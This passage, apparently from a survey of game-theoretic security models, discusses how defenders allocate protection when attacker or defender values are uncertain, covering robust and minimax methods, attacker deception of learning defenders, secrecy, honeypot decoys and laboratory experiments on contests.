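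Wang (2013), in *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries*, reports that in these models, a defender who is less certain of the attacker's values should rely more on its own. It is less clear how much the degree of uncertainty matters. Wang notes that it had little effect on the best allocation in a model by Bier and colleagues but a large effect in one by Jenelius and colleagues. The two models assumed different probability distributions for the attacker's values, so a defender should probably try more than one distribution before relying on the result.

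### Planning without probabilities

A defender who can't put probabilities on the attacker's values may still know their limits. Suppose the defender knows that node 1 is worth between 2 and 4 to the attacker and node 2 between 5 and 8. The attacker who finds node 1 most attractive relative to node 2 has values of 4 and 5. Guarding node 1 for 44 percent of the time is just enough to send that attacker, and every other attacker in the range, to node 2. The defender then loses at most 0.89, compared with 0.67 if it knew that the values were 3 and 6.

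Wider intervals give a weaker guarantee. Once the intervals allow for an attacker who values node 1 at least four times as much as node 2, the defender has to spend 80 percent of the time guarding node 1 and can only guarantee a loss of no more than 1.6, the same as if it knew nothing about the attacker's values.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, put the limit on the attacker's behaviour instead. They assume that, among all options less than some amount δ worse than its best one, the attacker chooses whichever hurts the defender most. This allows for a defender who may have misjudged the attacker's values, or an attacker who may have misread the coverage or miscalculated. If the defender believes that the attacker's values are 3 and 6 and sets δ at 0.6, this method gives the same coverage of 40 and 60 percent as the wider margin described earlier. In most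 games, the defender's loss from this caution shrinks smoothly to zero as δ does. However, in general Stackelberg games, even a close approximation to the best robust strategy is NP-hard to find.

The defender can also minimise its largest regret, where regret is its loss minus what it would have lost had it known the attacker's type. With types X and Y, guarding node 1 for 80 percent of the time produces no regret against Y but a regret of 0.93 against X. Lowering the coverage to 71 percent makes the regret 0.75 against both. This method requires a list of possible types but not their probabilities. It raises the worst possible loss from 1.6 to 2.35 in order to reduce the defender's regret if the attacker is easy to steer.

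The most cautious defender ignores the attacker's values and minimises the largest loss it could suffer, using only its own. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, studied a government that divides a fixed budget among many sites and may be unsure which ones terrorists prefer. Mathews and Lowenberg describe Powell's method as a minimax algorithm. Nikoofal and Gümüs (2014), in *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information*, give the steps of such an allocation for an attacker who shares the defender's values:

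1. Rank the nodes by their value to the defender.
2. Spend on the most valuable node until an attack there would cost no more than an attack on the next one.
3. Spend on both, keeping their expected losses equal, until they are level with the third node.
4. Continue in this way until the money runs out.

Suppose three nodes are worth 10, 6 and 3, the budget is 3, and each half unit of spending removes one unit of expected loss. The defender spends 2.5 on the first node, 0.5 on the second and nothing on the third. The expected loss from an attack is then 5 at either of the first two nodes and 3 at the third, so no attacker can cause an expected loss above 5. But if the attacker cares only about the third node, the whole budget protects nodes that it would never strike. Spending 1.5 on the third node would have reduced the expected loss there from 3 to zero.

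The table applies these methods to the guard game with types X and Y.

| Method | What the defender needs | Coverage of node 1 | Loss against X | Loss against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, 10% chance of Y | A probability for each type | 33% | 0.67 | 5.33 |
| Prior, 40% chance of Y | A probability for each type | 80% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Intervals of 2–4 and 5–8 | Limits on each of the attacker's values | 44% | 0.89 | 4.44 |
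| Minimax regret | A list of types | 71% | 1.41 | 2.35 |
| Minimax on own values | Nothing about the attacker | 80% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The intervals do badly against Y because Y's values lie outside them, and a worst-case guarantee covers only the cases the defender included. When X is the real attacker, every method over-protects node 1 except the prior that gives Y a 10 percent chance. Minimax on the defender's own values and the prior that gives Y a 40 percent chance over-protect it the most.

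Worst-case methods are also hard to apply when several defenders protect the same nodes. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* points out that the attacker who is worst for one defender may be harmless to another, so the group has no single worst case to plan for. The paper instead assumes that the attacker chooses at random, with most of the probability on options close to its best.

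### Preferences, rationality and capability

Nikoofal and Gümüs asked whether a government gains more from learning which target a terrorist prefers or from learning whether the terrorist is strategic, meaning that it takes defences into account when choosing a target. In their model, a nonstrategic terrorist always attacks its favourite target but adjusts its effort to the defences there.

The best defence against a strategic attacker spreads money to equalise the expected damage across targets, while the best defence against a nonstrategic one concentrates money on its favourite target. Using the wrong plan leads to much more damage. In numerical examples with two targets, the defender began with even odds on whether the attacker was strategic and on which target it preferred. Learning whether the attacker was strategic was generally more valuable than learning its preferred target, but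 the difference shrank when the nonstrategic attacker was likely to prefer the same target as the strategic one. Neither kind of information was valuable once the budget was large enough to protect both targets.

However, the comparison depends heavily on the main model's assumption that the strategic attacker has the same values as the defender and that the defender knows this. Under that assumption, the defender gains nothing from learning the strategic attacker's preferences. In the guard game with types X and Y, both types are strategic, and learning the attacker's preferences can cut the expected loss by a third.

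Nikoofal and Gümüs consider a strategic attacker who may rank two targets in the opposite order to the defender, and conclude that the defender should always put money into the target it values more. That can't be right in general. Suppose the targets are worth 0.8 and 0.2 to the defender, the attacker is 99 percent likely to have those values reversed, and the budget is 0.05. With an attack effectiveness of 0.4, as in their numerical examples, spending the budget on the less valuable target lowers the expected loss by about 0.03. Spending it on the more valuable one lowers the loss by only about 0.001, because the attacker will almost certainly attack the other target.

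The attacker's capability may matter as much as its preferences. Wang found that a defender who is very unsure what an attacker can do gains little from a precise estimate of what it wants. Hausken (2014), in *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain*, worked out when a defender facing both kinds of uncertainty prefers to spend less and accept a higher chance of successful attacks on both of its assets.

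### Attackers who want damage and attackers who want access

*Efficient Network Protection Games Against Multiple Types of Strategic Attackers* (Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy, 2021) models two types of intruder in computer networks. One wants to do as much damage as possible and values each node as the defender does. The other only wants to get in, so it values all nodes equally. The attacker and defender move simultaneously, protection costs money, and even full protection stops only some attacks.

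Against a known damage-seeker, the defender protects the most valuable nodes down to a cutoff. Against a known infiltrator, it protects either every node or none. Protecting a node is worthwhile only if an attack there is likely enough to justify the cost. When protection is expensive, the infiltrator can spread its attacks so thinly that no node is worth protecting, so the defender protects none. When protection is cheap, the infiltrator can't keep the probability of attack low enough at every node, and the defender makes all nodes equally hard to enter, regardless of how much it values each one.

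In the follow-up *Cost-Efficient Network Protection Games Against Uncertain Types of Cyber-Attackers*, Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy assume that the defender knows only the probability of each attacker type. They prove that the two types then share at most one target. If a damage-seeker is willing to attack a less valuable node, any more valuable node must be better protected. An infiltrator, who doesn't care about value, will therefore avoid the more valuable node. As a result, damage-seekers target nodes at the top of the defender's ranking and infiltrators target those at the bottom.

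The paper's example has five nodes, with values from 0.5 down to 0.3, and a 60 percent chance that the attacker is a damage-seeker rather than an infiltrator. When protection is cheap, the defender guards only the three most valuable nodes, as it would if infiltrators didn't exist, and an infiltrator gets in unopposed through one of the other two. If the chance of a damage-seeker falls to 50 percent and protection is almost free, the paper's formulas give all five nodes some protection. When protection is expensive, the defender guards fewer nodes and leaves part of its capacity unused.

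### Learning from past attacks

An attacker who strikes repeatedly gives away information about its values. Suppose the defender in the guard game believes the attacker has a 40 percent chance of being type Y. If the defender guards node 1 with a probability of 79 percent instead of 80, X will strike node 2 and Y will strike node 1, so the defender learns the type from a single attack. This raises the expected loss from that attack from 1.6 to 1.62, but knowing the type then reduces the expected loss from each later attack by 0.56 on average.

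But an attacker who expects this can deceive the defender. If X strikes node 2, it gains 4.74 on average from the first attack but only 2 from each later one, because the defender now knows its type. If X instead strikes node 1, as Y would, it gains only 0.63 from the first attack, but the defender takes it for Y and guards node 1 with probability 0.8. At that coverage Y would be indifferent between the nodes, so X can then strike node 2 without revealing its type and gain 4.8 on average each time. By the second later attack, X has gained more in total than it would have by striking node 2 from the start.

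*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes imitation, in which the attacker acts as if it had different values, as probably the simplest and most common way to mislead a defender who is trying to learn. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) proved that an attacker in a security game can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to the minimax strategy for the defender's own values, which the defender could have computed without learning anything. If that strategy leaves every node partly but not fully guarded, the attacker can get this result by pretending to value each node exactly as the defender does.

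In one example, the defender values two nodes at 1 each, while the attacker values them at 3 and 1. If the attacker is honest about its values, it gains 0.75 and the defender loses 0.25. By pretending to value both nodes at 1, the attacker doubles its gain to 1.5 and the defender's loss to 0.5. The same problem arises outside security games. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower can always compute fake payoffs that are optimal or nearly optimal.

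Gan, Guo and colleagues leave out both sides' gains and losses while the defender is learning, because they expect the learned strategy to stay in use for a long time. That is reasonable for poachers or fare dodgers, who act often, but a group planning one large attack has no later attacks in which to make up for what it lost by lying. Gan, Guo and colleagues also assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence permanently, since dropping it would alert the defender.

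The attacker can't manipulate methods that rely on intervals or a fixed prior in this way, because they don't use its responses, but these methods give the defender weaker strategies. Gan, Guo and colleagues propose instead that the defender commit in advance to a policy, a rule that sets the coverage for each type the attacker appears to be.

In the guard game, the defender could announce that it will guard node 1 a third of the time against an apparent X and 79 percent of the time, instead of 80, against an apparent Y. A real Y then strictly prefers node 1, so X must also attack node 1 to keep passing as Y. X earns only 0.63 per attack that way, but it would earn 2 by behaving honestly. The policy raises the defender's loss against a real Y from 1.6 to 1.68. With a 40 percent chance of Y, the defender expects to lose 1.07, almost as little as the 1.04 it would lose if it knew the attacker's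 type.

Gan, Guo and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy by their measure of quality, and a simpler method for when the defender has no list of possible attacker types. In randomly generated games, the defender did significantly better with either method than by ignoring the manipulation. A policy works only if the attacker knows it, either because the defender announces it or because the attacker has watched the defender long enough to work it out.

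## When the attacker does not know which node matters

An attacker who can see the coverage and cares only about its own values doesn't need to know the defender's. If the attacker can't see the coverage, not knowing the defender's values can work in the defender's favor. Suppose the attacker values nodes 1 and 2 at 3 and 6, and the defender is equally likely to value them at 8 and 2 or at 2 and 8. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes node 1 a fifth of the time and gains 2 on average, as it would if it knew the defender's values were 8 and 2. A defender with those values still loses 1.6 on average. But a defender with values 2 and 8 always guards node 2 and loses only 0.4, instead of the 1.6 it would lose if the attacker knew its values.

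An attacker's ignorance reduces its own gain when that gain depends on the defender's loss. For instance, a ransom gang may not know which system a hospital needs most. Suppose two nodes are worth 8 and 2 to both sides, but only the defender knows which is which. The attacker thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, and the defender has one guard.

| What the attacker knows | Coverage of the node worth 8 | Defender's expected loss |
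|---|---|---|
| Which node is worth 8 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Only the coverage, which differs between the nodes | 80% | 1.6 |
| Only the coverage, which is the same at both nodes | 50% | 2.5 |
| Neither the values nor the coverage | 100% | 1 |

In the last row, the attacker can only guess. Half the time it attacks the guarded node, and the other half it gets the node worth 2. In the second row, the defender gains nothing from being the only one told which node matters, because its coverage reveals the answer. Covering both nodes equally would hide this but leave the valuable node unguarded too often.

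The attacker has a similar problem when only some nodes are real, such as when an intruder is looking for one database among ten similar machines.

### A contest in which only one side knows the values

In *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2019) calculated how much budget a player can replace with knowledge of which node matters most. In their General Lotto game, one of three nodes is worth 1 to both sides, and the other two are worth smaller amounts, α and β. Each node is equally likely to be the one worth 1. One player knows which node it is, and the other knows only the probabilities. Either the attacker or the defender could be the informed player, but in this section it is the defender.

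Both players allocate their budgets at the same time, so the defender's spending can't reveal anything. A player's payoff is the value it wins minus the value it loses, as a share of the total. Let γ be the defender's budget divided by the attacker's. If γ is at most a third, the defender's equilibrium payoff is

3γ/(1 + α + β) − 1

If neither player knew which node was valuable, it would be γ − 1.

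The attacker must treat the three nodes alike, so it sends each a random amount that averages a third of its budget. The defender ignores the two lesser nodes. With probability 1 − 3γ it also sends nothing to the valuable node, and otherwise it sends that node a random amount from the same range as the attacker. It therefore wins the valuable node with probability 3γ/2, which gives the formula.

Suppose the defender has a third of the attacker's budget and the two lesser nodes are worth almost nothing. The defender can match the attacker's average spending at the one node that matters, so its payoff is 0. If it did not know which node mattered, its payoff would be −2/3. The table also gives payoffs for larger budgets, with the two lesser nodes equal in value.

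| Defender's budget as a share of the attacker's | Neither side informed | Defender informed, lesser nodes worth half as much | Defender informed, lesser nodes worth almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | −0.67 | −0.5 | 0 |
| One half | −0.5 | −0.29 | 0.33 |
| Equal | 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

Information is worth most when nearly all the value is on one node, because an attacker without it then wastes two thirds of its spending. If all three nodes were worth the same, the information would be useless. Paarporn and colleagues also calculated that an uninformed player should be willing to give up as much as two thirds of its budget for the information when the lesser nodes are worth almost nothing. When they are worth half as much as the valuable node, a player with at most half its rival's budget should give up no more than a third.

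These results depend on the Lotto budget rule, which lets the defender sometimes send more than its whole budget to the valuable node. In a Colonel Blotto game, where the budget is a hard limit, an attacker with slightly more than three times the defender's budget could divide its own budget equally among the three nodes. Each node would then receive more than the defender's whole budget, so the defender's information would be useless.

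With two nodes and hard budget limits, the weaker player never comes out ahead, however well informed it is, because the stronger player can put more than its rival's entire budget on one node and be sure to win it. Information still reduces the weaker player's losses. For example, say the nodes are worth 0.8 and 0.2, and only the weaker player, which has 70 percent of its rival's budget, knows which is which. Its payoff is −0.11, compared with −0.33 if neither player knew.

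### How protection gives value away

When the attacker can see protection before choosing a target, heavy protection suggests something worth taking. Baumann and Friehe (2012) studied this problem for burglary in *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information*. A camera outside a house makes a break-in harder, but it also suggests that the owner has valuables.

In their model, thieves can see whether a house is protected but not what is inside. They move towards whichever group of houses offers the better return, until crowding makes the returns equal. Suppose unprotected houses hold $20,000 of property on average and protected ones $50,000, and a thief can expect to take 90 percent of the property in an unprotected house and 60 percent in a protected one. Before crowding, the expected takings are $18,000 from an unprotected house and $30,000 from a protected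 one, so the protected houses will attract more thieves per house.

An attacker's uncertainty about which node matters can reverse Bier's finding that separate owners spend too much. Baumann and Friehe also find overspending when thieves can see what each house contains. But when the contents are hidden, protection can attract thieves, and owners may protect themselves too little. Baumann and Friehe suggest that these effects could help explain why some studies find that protection moves crime elsewhere and others don't.

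Owners might avoid the problem by hiding their protection as well. In *Hide or Show?* (Baumann, Denter and Friehe, 2019), each owner's property has one of two values, and owners choose whether thieves can see their defences. The model always has an equilibrium with visible defences, but it has one in which both kinds of owner hide their defences only under restrictive conditions.

### Private knowledge of vulnerability

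A defender may also know better than the attacker how easy a node is to attack. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studied a defender who must allocate resources before the attacker strikes. Spending more on a highly vulnerable site reduces the damage from an attack there, but the attacker may infer from the spending that the site is weak.

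For example, suppose a defender has two depots, each worth 10 to both sides. Attacks on depot 2 succeed half the time. Attacks on depot 1 normally succeed 40 percent of the time, but the defender knows that a broken alarm has raised this to 80 percent. The attacker thinks there is a one in ten chance of this fault, so it expects a success rate of 44 percent at depot 1 and strikes depot 2. The defender loses 5 on average. If the defender posts extra guards at depot 1, the success rate there falls to 60 percent. But if only a defender with a broken alarm would post them, the attacker infers from the guards that the alarm is broken and strikes depot 1, and the defender's average loss rises to 6.

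Powell found that the need for secrecy generally outweighs the need to protect more vulnerable sites when an extra unit of spending does no more good at those sites than at less vulnerable ones. The defender then "pools", allocating its resources in the same way whatever it knows about vulnerability. When an extra unit of spending does more good at the more vulnerable sites, the need to protect them may outweigh the need for secrecy.

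The condition makes sense because a defender with a weaker site has more to lose from drawing an attack there. If extra spending does no more good there than at a stronger site, the defender has no stronger reason to spend. When the secret is the site's value, a defender with a more valuable site also has more to lose from drawing an attack, but has a stronger reason to spend because each extra guard is more useful there.

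Pooling doesn't automatically carry over to games where only the defender knows which node is valuable. In the game with nodes worth 8 and 2, pooling would mean covering both nodes equally and losing 2.5 on average. A defender who covers the valuable node 80 percent of the time loses only 1.6 on average wherever the attacker strikes, even if the attacker works out which node is valuable, so pooling can't be an equilibrium in that game.

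Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, interpret Powell's pooling as a form of secrecy. In one of their examples, only the defender knows the value of its site, which is worth 10 to both sides with probability 0.9 and 20 otherwise. In each of two periods, the defender can disclose its defences truthfully for free, keep them secret at a cost of 1, or lie about them at a cost of 2. An attack costs the attacker 4 and succeeds 40 percent of the time.

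The attacker attacks a site of unknown value because it expects to take 4.4 from it, whereas attacking a site it knows to be worth 10 would only cover the cost of the attack. In the equilibrium that Zhuang and colleagues report, the low-value defender pays for secrecy in the first period to distinguish itself from a high-value defender, and the attacker then leaves it alone in the second.

However, the high-value defender would gain even more by choosing secrecy too. Secrecy would reduce its payoff by 1 but avoid an expected loss of 8 in the second period, or 7.2 after discounting. The numerical method rules out this move by giving a large negative payoff to any defender whose type the attacker has misjudged. Without that penalty, the reported outcome is not an equilibrium, because secrecy can't distinguish the low-value defender if it reduces both types' payoffs equally and benefits the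 high-value type more.

### Decoys

A defender can also add worthless nodes as decoys. A honeypot, for example, is a computer that looks like part of the real network but does no important work. An attacker who targets it wastes time and reveals their methods to the defender.

In *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) modelled an attacker who can see how busy each machine looks but not whether it is real or a decoy (a honeypot). Real machines look as busy as their work makes them, while the defender chooses how busy the honeypots look. When there are few honeypots, the defender always makes them look busy, and the attacker still strikes every machine. When honeypots exceed a certain share of the machines, the defender sometimes makes them look quiet, and the attacker strikes busy-looking machines only some of the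 time.

For example, suppose half of the real machines look busy. The attacker gains a net 8 from striking one of these and loses 4 from striking a busy-looking honeypot. If p is the share of honeypots and all of them look busy, attacking busy machines is worthwhile as long as (1 − p) × 0.5 × 8 is at least 4p. The attacker begins to hold back when more than half of all machines are honeypots. The threshold would be lower if the attacker lost more by striking a honeypot or if fewer real machines looked busy.

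A defender can also use real protection as a decoy by giving some of it to a worthless node. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Deceptive Resource Allocation Game, in which the defender knows which of several candidate nodes is real and the attacker doesn't. At each step, the attacker moves through a network and the defender sends resources to one candidate. The attacker sees which candidate received them and updates its belief about which one is real.

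In the main example, the attacker crosses a four-by-four grid towards node A or node B. It initially believes that A is real with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. The defender earns 1 for each step in which it reinforces the real node before the attacker reaches either node, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real one. The game ends when the attacker reaches either node or after a fixed number of steps.

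If A is real, the defender reinforces A on the first step with probability 0.71. If B is real, it still reinforces A with probability 0.16. When the attacker sees resources go to A, Bayes' rule therefore gives its new belief that A is real as

(0.2 × 0.71) / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.16) ≈ 0.53

On one of the attacker's possible routes, the defender then keeps reinforcing A whichever node is real, so the attacker learns nothing more. The attacker reaches a fork between the two nodes with its belief still at 0.53. At that belief, both directions give the same expected result, so it has no reason to prefer one. The defender sometimes gives up a point by reinforcing the wrong node, but it has to do this to keep the attacker unsure at the fork.

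Computing such a strategy is awkward because the defender's choices change the attacker's beliefs, and those beliefs affect which choices are good later. Written directly, the problem multiplies unknown probabilities from different steps. Pan and colleagues avoid this with a linear programme, an optimisation problem that has no such products and that standard software can solve:

1. List every possible history of moves by both sides.
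2. For each history, use one variable for the joint probability that a given node is real and that the defender takes a given action there. This variable combines the attacker's belief with the defender's strategy.
3. Require the probabilities to add up correctly from one step to the next.
4. Require the value assigned to each history to be no more than the defender can achieve against any move by the attacker, and maximise the value at the start.

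Dividing the resulting probabilities by their totals gives the defender's strategy. A matching programme, called the dual, gives the attacker's strategy. The method works for any network and any number of candidate nodes, but the number of histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

In the grid example, the defender's expected payoff is −16.68. If the defender had to announce which node was real, the attacker would attack that node. The defender would then get −19 if A was real and −21 if B was, or −20.6 on average. Keeping the secret and using it well therefore improves the defender's result by 3.92, or 19 percent.

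Almost all of this improvement comes from not telling the attacker which node is real, and little of it comes from deception. If the defender pooled by always reinforcing B, whichever node was real, the attacker would learn nothing, and its best response would be to go straight to B. The defender would then get −21 with probability 0.8 and zero otherwise, or −16.8 on average, which is only 0.12 worse than the equilibrium result. Carefully chosen decoys may help more when the attacker is less confident at the start.

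The secret helps the defender only if the defender's moves don't reveal it. Always reinforcing the real node also gives the defender −16.68 against the attacker's equilibrium strategy. But an attacker who expected this would identify the real node after one step, and the defender's payoff would fall back to −20.6.

### Publishing defences or hiding them

Bier argues that a defender should generally publish its defences, because it then has the advantage of committing first. In Bier's model, attackers already know what they want, so they learn nothing about which nodes are valuable from seeing the defences.

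The argument assumes that the defender has allocated its resources well. A defender that has protected low-value nodes and left valuable ones unprotected would prefer to hide the allocation, because publishing it would send attackers to the valuable nodes.

It also assumes that the defender can divide its protection finely and that each extra unit does less good than the last. Bier gives air marshals as an exception. If every flight could have a marshal, it might be best for them to be visibly armed. If there are too few marshals for every flight, the authorities need to keep secret which flights have one, but they could still publish the odds of a flight having one, as in the guard game.

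Secrecy becomes more useful when the attacker is unsure which nodes are valuable, because the attacker can use visible defences to guess. This is especially true if it wants to destroy whatever the defender values most. Bier suggests that the defender might hide its spending or protect some worthless nodes to mislead the attacker. Publicising strong defences can also attract attackers who seek the prestige of beating them, as some hackers do.

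The choice between disclosure and secrecy also depends on whether the two sides value the nodes differently. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues compared publishing defences with hiding some of them. In their model, the defender's private information is the number of guards it has, not the nodes' values. In the paper's example, a police station has either one or two patrols, with equal probability, to protect three districts. Districts A and B are each worth 12 to both sides, and C is worth 2.

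If the police publish their strategy, they lose 6 on average with one patrol and 1.5 with two. If they always show only one patrol, the attacker can't tell whether there is a second. It attacks A or B, because it expects to gain 3 there and at most 2 from C. When there is a second patrol, both A and B are covered and the police lose nothing. With one patrol they still lose 6 on average, so hiding the second patrol reduces their overall average loss from 3.75 to 3.

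The result changes if the police also gain 8 from stopping an attack on C, while the attacker's payoffs stay the same. With two patrols, the police can now expect to gain 0.5 by publishing a strategy that steers the attacker to C, compared with zero from secrecy. Guo and colleagues proved that when one side's gain always equals the other's loss, hiding patrols is at least as good for the defender as publishing its strategy. Publishing can be better when gains and losses don't match in this way, because the defender then has a node it would prefer the attacker to choose.

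In the guard game, too, publishing the coverage helps the defender against an attacker known to prefer a different node, but hiding it helps when both sides want the same node and only the defender knows which one it is.

Lying about defences can also work if enough other defenders tell the truth. In another example from Zhuang and colleagues, patrols deter an attack, but one defender in ten finds them expensive, so it builds barriers and falsely claims to have patrols. Lying costs it 2, while real patrols would cost it 4 and an attack would cost it 10 on average. The attacker stays away because nine out of ten such claims are true. If the attacker never finds out what the defences were, the defender can repeat the lie in the next period.

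Zhuang and colleagues found few equilibria with secrecy or deception, although defenders often use both in practice. They suspect this is partly because game theory assumes that attackers are fully rational and know the structure of the game, whereas real attackers may be easier to fool.

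## What laboratory experiments found

Chowdhury, Kovenock and colleagues (2021), in *Focality and Asymmetry in Multi-battle Contests*, point out that nobody can observe what a target is worth to real combatants, so field data can hardly show whether they put the right amount of effort into it. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the two sides' values, a_i and d_i, through payments and can raise one without changing the other.

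The participants in the experiments below were students, who earned about $15 to $30 on average for a session of up to 90 minutes. Several sets of instructions used neutral words such as "boxes" or "objects", so feelings about terrorism or crime were unlikely to affect play.

### Raising the attacker's prize

In a weakest-link network, the attacker needs to capture only one node. Theory predicts that the attacker will attack at most one node under the all-pay rule but every node under the lottery rule. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) tested both predictions with 96 undergraduates at Purdue University.

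Each network had four nodes. The defender earned 200 tokens for keeping all four, and the attacker earned either 40 or 80 for taking at least one. Both sides lost whatever they spent, win or lose. Half the students played under each rule, with 20 rounds at each attacker prize. They met a new opponent every round and swapped roles after ten rounds.

| Rule | Attacker's prize | Attacker's spending per node: predicted, observed | Defender's spending per node: predicted, observed | Attacker wins: predicted, observed |
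|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 40 | 3.2, 4.4 | 16.1, 19.4 | 52%, 51% |
| Lottery | 80 | 5.3, 7.8 | 13.1, 19.3 | 74%, 68% |
| All-pay | 40 | 4.0, 4.4 | 20.0, 24.4 | 40%, 33% |
| All-pay | 80 | 6.3, 7.7 | 15.6, 15.8 | 69%, 68% |

Doubling the attacker's prize made attackers spend more and win more often under both rules, as theory predicts. Theory also predicts that defenders will spend less. They did so under the all-pay rule but not under the lottery rule, although the paper's abstract reports a fall under both. When the attacker's prize was larger, lottery defenders gave up slightly more often, but those who fought spent more. They lost 14 tokens a round on average, when they could have avoided any loss by spending nothing.

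Under the all-pay rule, students also stayed out of the fight about as often as predicted. With the smaller prize, attackers stayed out 28 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 20 percent. With the larger prize, defenders left the whole network unprotected 30 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 37.5 percent.

Attackers concentrated their effort under both rules. Under the all-pay rule, they attacked at most one node in 89 percent of rounds with the smaller prize and 81 percent with the larger one. Under the lottery rule, they should always have attacked all four nodes, but they did so in only 24 percent of rounds with the smaller prize and 32 percent with the larger one. In more than half of the lottery rounds, they attacked at most one node.

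Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally concentrate on only as many nodes as they need to win, which here is one. If so, the theory's success under the all-pay rule is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because this simple habit would produce the same behaviour.

Attacking only one node may not have reduced lottery attackers' earnings much. When Kovenock and colleagues left out attackers who spent more than twice the predicted amount, those who attacked one node earned less than those who attacked all four (3.8 tokens against 6.7 with the smaller prize, and 23.4 against 29.5 with the larger). With every attacker included, the two groups earned nearly the same, because many of the heavy spenders had attacked all four nodes. Attackers' earnings therefore gave them little reason to spread out.

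### A defender who should give up

Changing the defender's prize produced a clearer failure. In *Fight or Flight?* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2012), a defender had to hold one position through a series of battles, each fought under the all-pay rule. The attacker earned 50 francs, the laboratory's currency, for winning any battle, while the defender earned its prize only by winning them all.

Suppose there are three battles and the defender's prize is 100. In an all-pay contest, only the side with more at stake expects a net gain, equal to the difference between the two stakes. To find the best strategy, work backwards:

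1. In the third battle, the defender fights for 100 and the attacker for 50, so the defender expects a net gain of 50.
2. Winning the second battle is therefore worth 50 to the defender. It is also worth 50 to the attacker, so neither side expects a net gain.
3. Winning the first battle is therefore worth nothing to the defender, who should spend nothing and give up at once.

If the defender's prize is 150, each stage is worth 50 more to the defender, so it should fight. With the same prize but four battles, it should give up. In general, with n battles, the defender should fight only if its prize is more than n − 1 times the attacker's.

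Deck and Sheremeta tested these three cases with 96 undergraduates at Chapman University. Each student played one case 20 times, 10 as the attacker and 10 as the defender.

| Battles | Defender's prize | Defender's first-battle spending: predicted, observed | Attacker's first-battle spending: predicted, observed | Defender wins every battle: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 25, 26.8 | 25, 18.0 | 31%, 41% |
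| 3 | 100 | 0, 15.0 | 0.1, 12.4 | 0%, 29% |
| 4 | 150 | 0, 18.4 | 0.1, 13.1 | 0%, 27% |

As predicted, defenders did better with a larger prize and worse with an extra battle. But when spending nothing was the best choice in theory, they did so less than 5 percent of the time. They lost 7.5 francs on average in the second case and 17.4 in the third, though they would have lost nothing by giving up. Practice didn't help, as total spending showed no trend over the 20 contests.

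Players also timed their spending differently than predicted. In the first case, the attacker's spending should fall from 25 francs in the first battle to 12.5 in the second and 8.3 in the third, but attackers spent 18, 13 and 17. Defenders should spend 25 francs in each battle, but their spending rose from 27 to 33 and then 39.

Deck and Sheremeta suggest that the students may have enjoyed winning for its own sake. If so, the experimenter controls only the monetary part of d_i. In their model, a defender who spends 15 francs in the first battle of the second case must value success at about 139 francs instead of 100, and spending 18.4 in the third case implies a value of about 193 instead of 150. Both figures are consistent with winning itself being worth about 40 francs. But enjoyment of winning doesn't explain why attackers often saved their effort for one large assault. In nearly half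 of the contests that lasted at least three battles, the attacker's largest bid was at least ten times their next largest.

It is less clear why defenders gave up fairly often in the four-node experiment but almost never in the siege. Perhaps working backwards through several battles is harder than seeing that four nodes are expensive to defend at once. The two studies also used different prizes, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

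### When a node stands out

People may put extra effort into a node because it catches their attention, even when it is worth no more than the others. This effect is hard to distinguish from high value in the field, because a target's fame may itself make it worth more to an attacker. Chowdhury and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 320 participants. Some participants saw four boxes of equal value, one of which looked different. Others saw four boxes with one worth slightly more or less than the rest, or four identical boxes.

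In each of 20 rounds, two players divided their budgets over the boxes under the lottery rule. In some sessions both players had 200 tokens, while in others one had 200 and the other 160. The boxes were worth 60 points in total, and each player earned the value of the boxes they won. In equilibrium, the share of the budget each player spends on a box equals the box's share of the total value, as in Masucci and Silva's advertising model when both firms' values are proportional.

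| What sets one box apart | Its value, and that of each other box | Equilibrium share of budget | Observed share, equal budgets | Observed share, stronger player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15, 15 | 25% | 25.7% | 24.8% |
| A black circle instead of a white one | 15, 15 | 25% | 27.3% | 26.1% |
| A higher value | 16.5, 14.5 | 27.5% | 31.7% | 33.0% |
| A lower value | 13.5, 15.5 | 22.5% | 19.3% | Not tested |

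When the boxes were identical, players came very close to the equilibrium. Players spent extra on the black circle although it did not affect anyone's earnings. A real difference in value had a larger effect, and players exaggerated it in both directions. All of these deviations from equilibrium were statistically significant.

Players did not respond sensibly to one another's mistakes. If an opponent spends somewhat too much on a box, the best response is to spend slightly less there. Spending as much as players did on the black box would make sense only against an opponent who put more than 80 percent of its budget there, which happened in fewer than 0.5 percent of cases. Against an opponent playing the equilibrium, however, these mistakes reduced a player's expected earnings by only 1.4 to 4.1 percent. The average share spent on the black box did not change significantly between the first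 and second halves of the session.

The exaggeration could mislead anyone who estimates values from spending. An analyst who assumed equilibrium play would conclude that the higher-value box was worth 19 points instead of 16.5, and that the black box was worth 16.4 instead of 15. Similarly, an attacker drawn to a landmark could appear to value it more than they really do.

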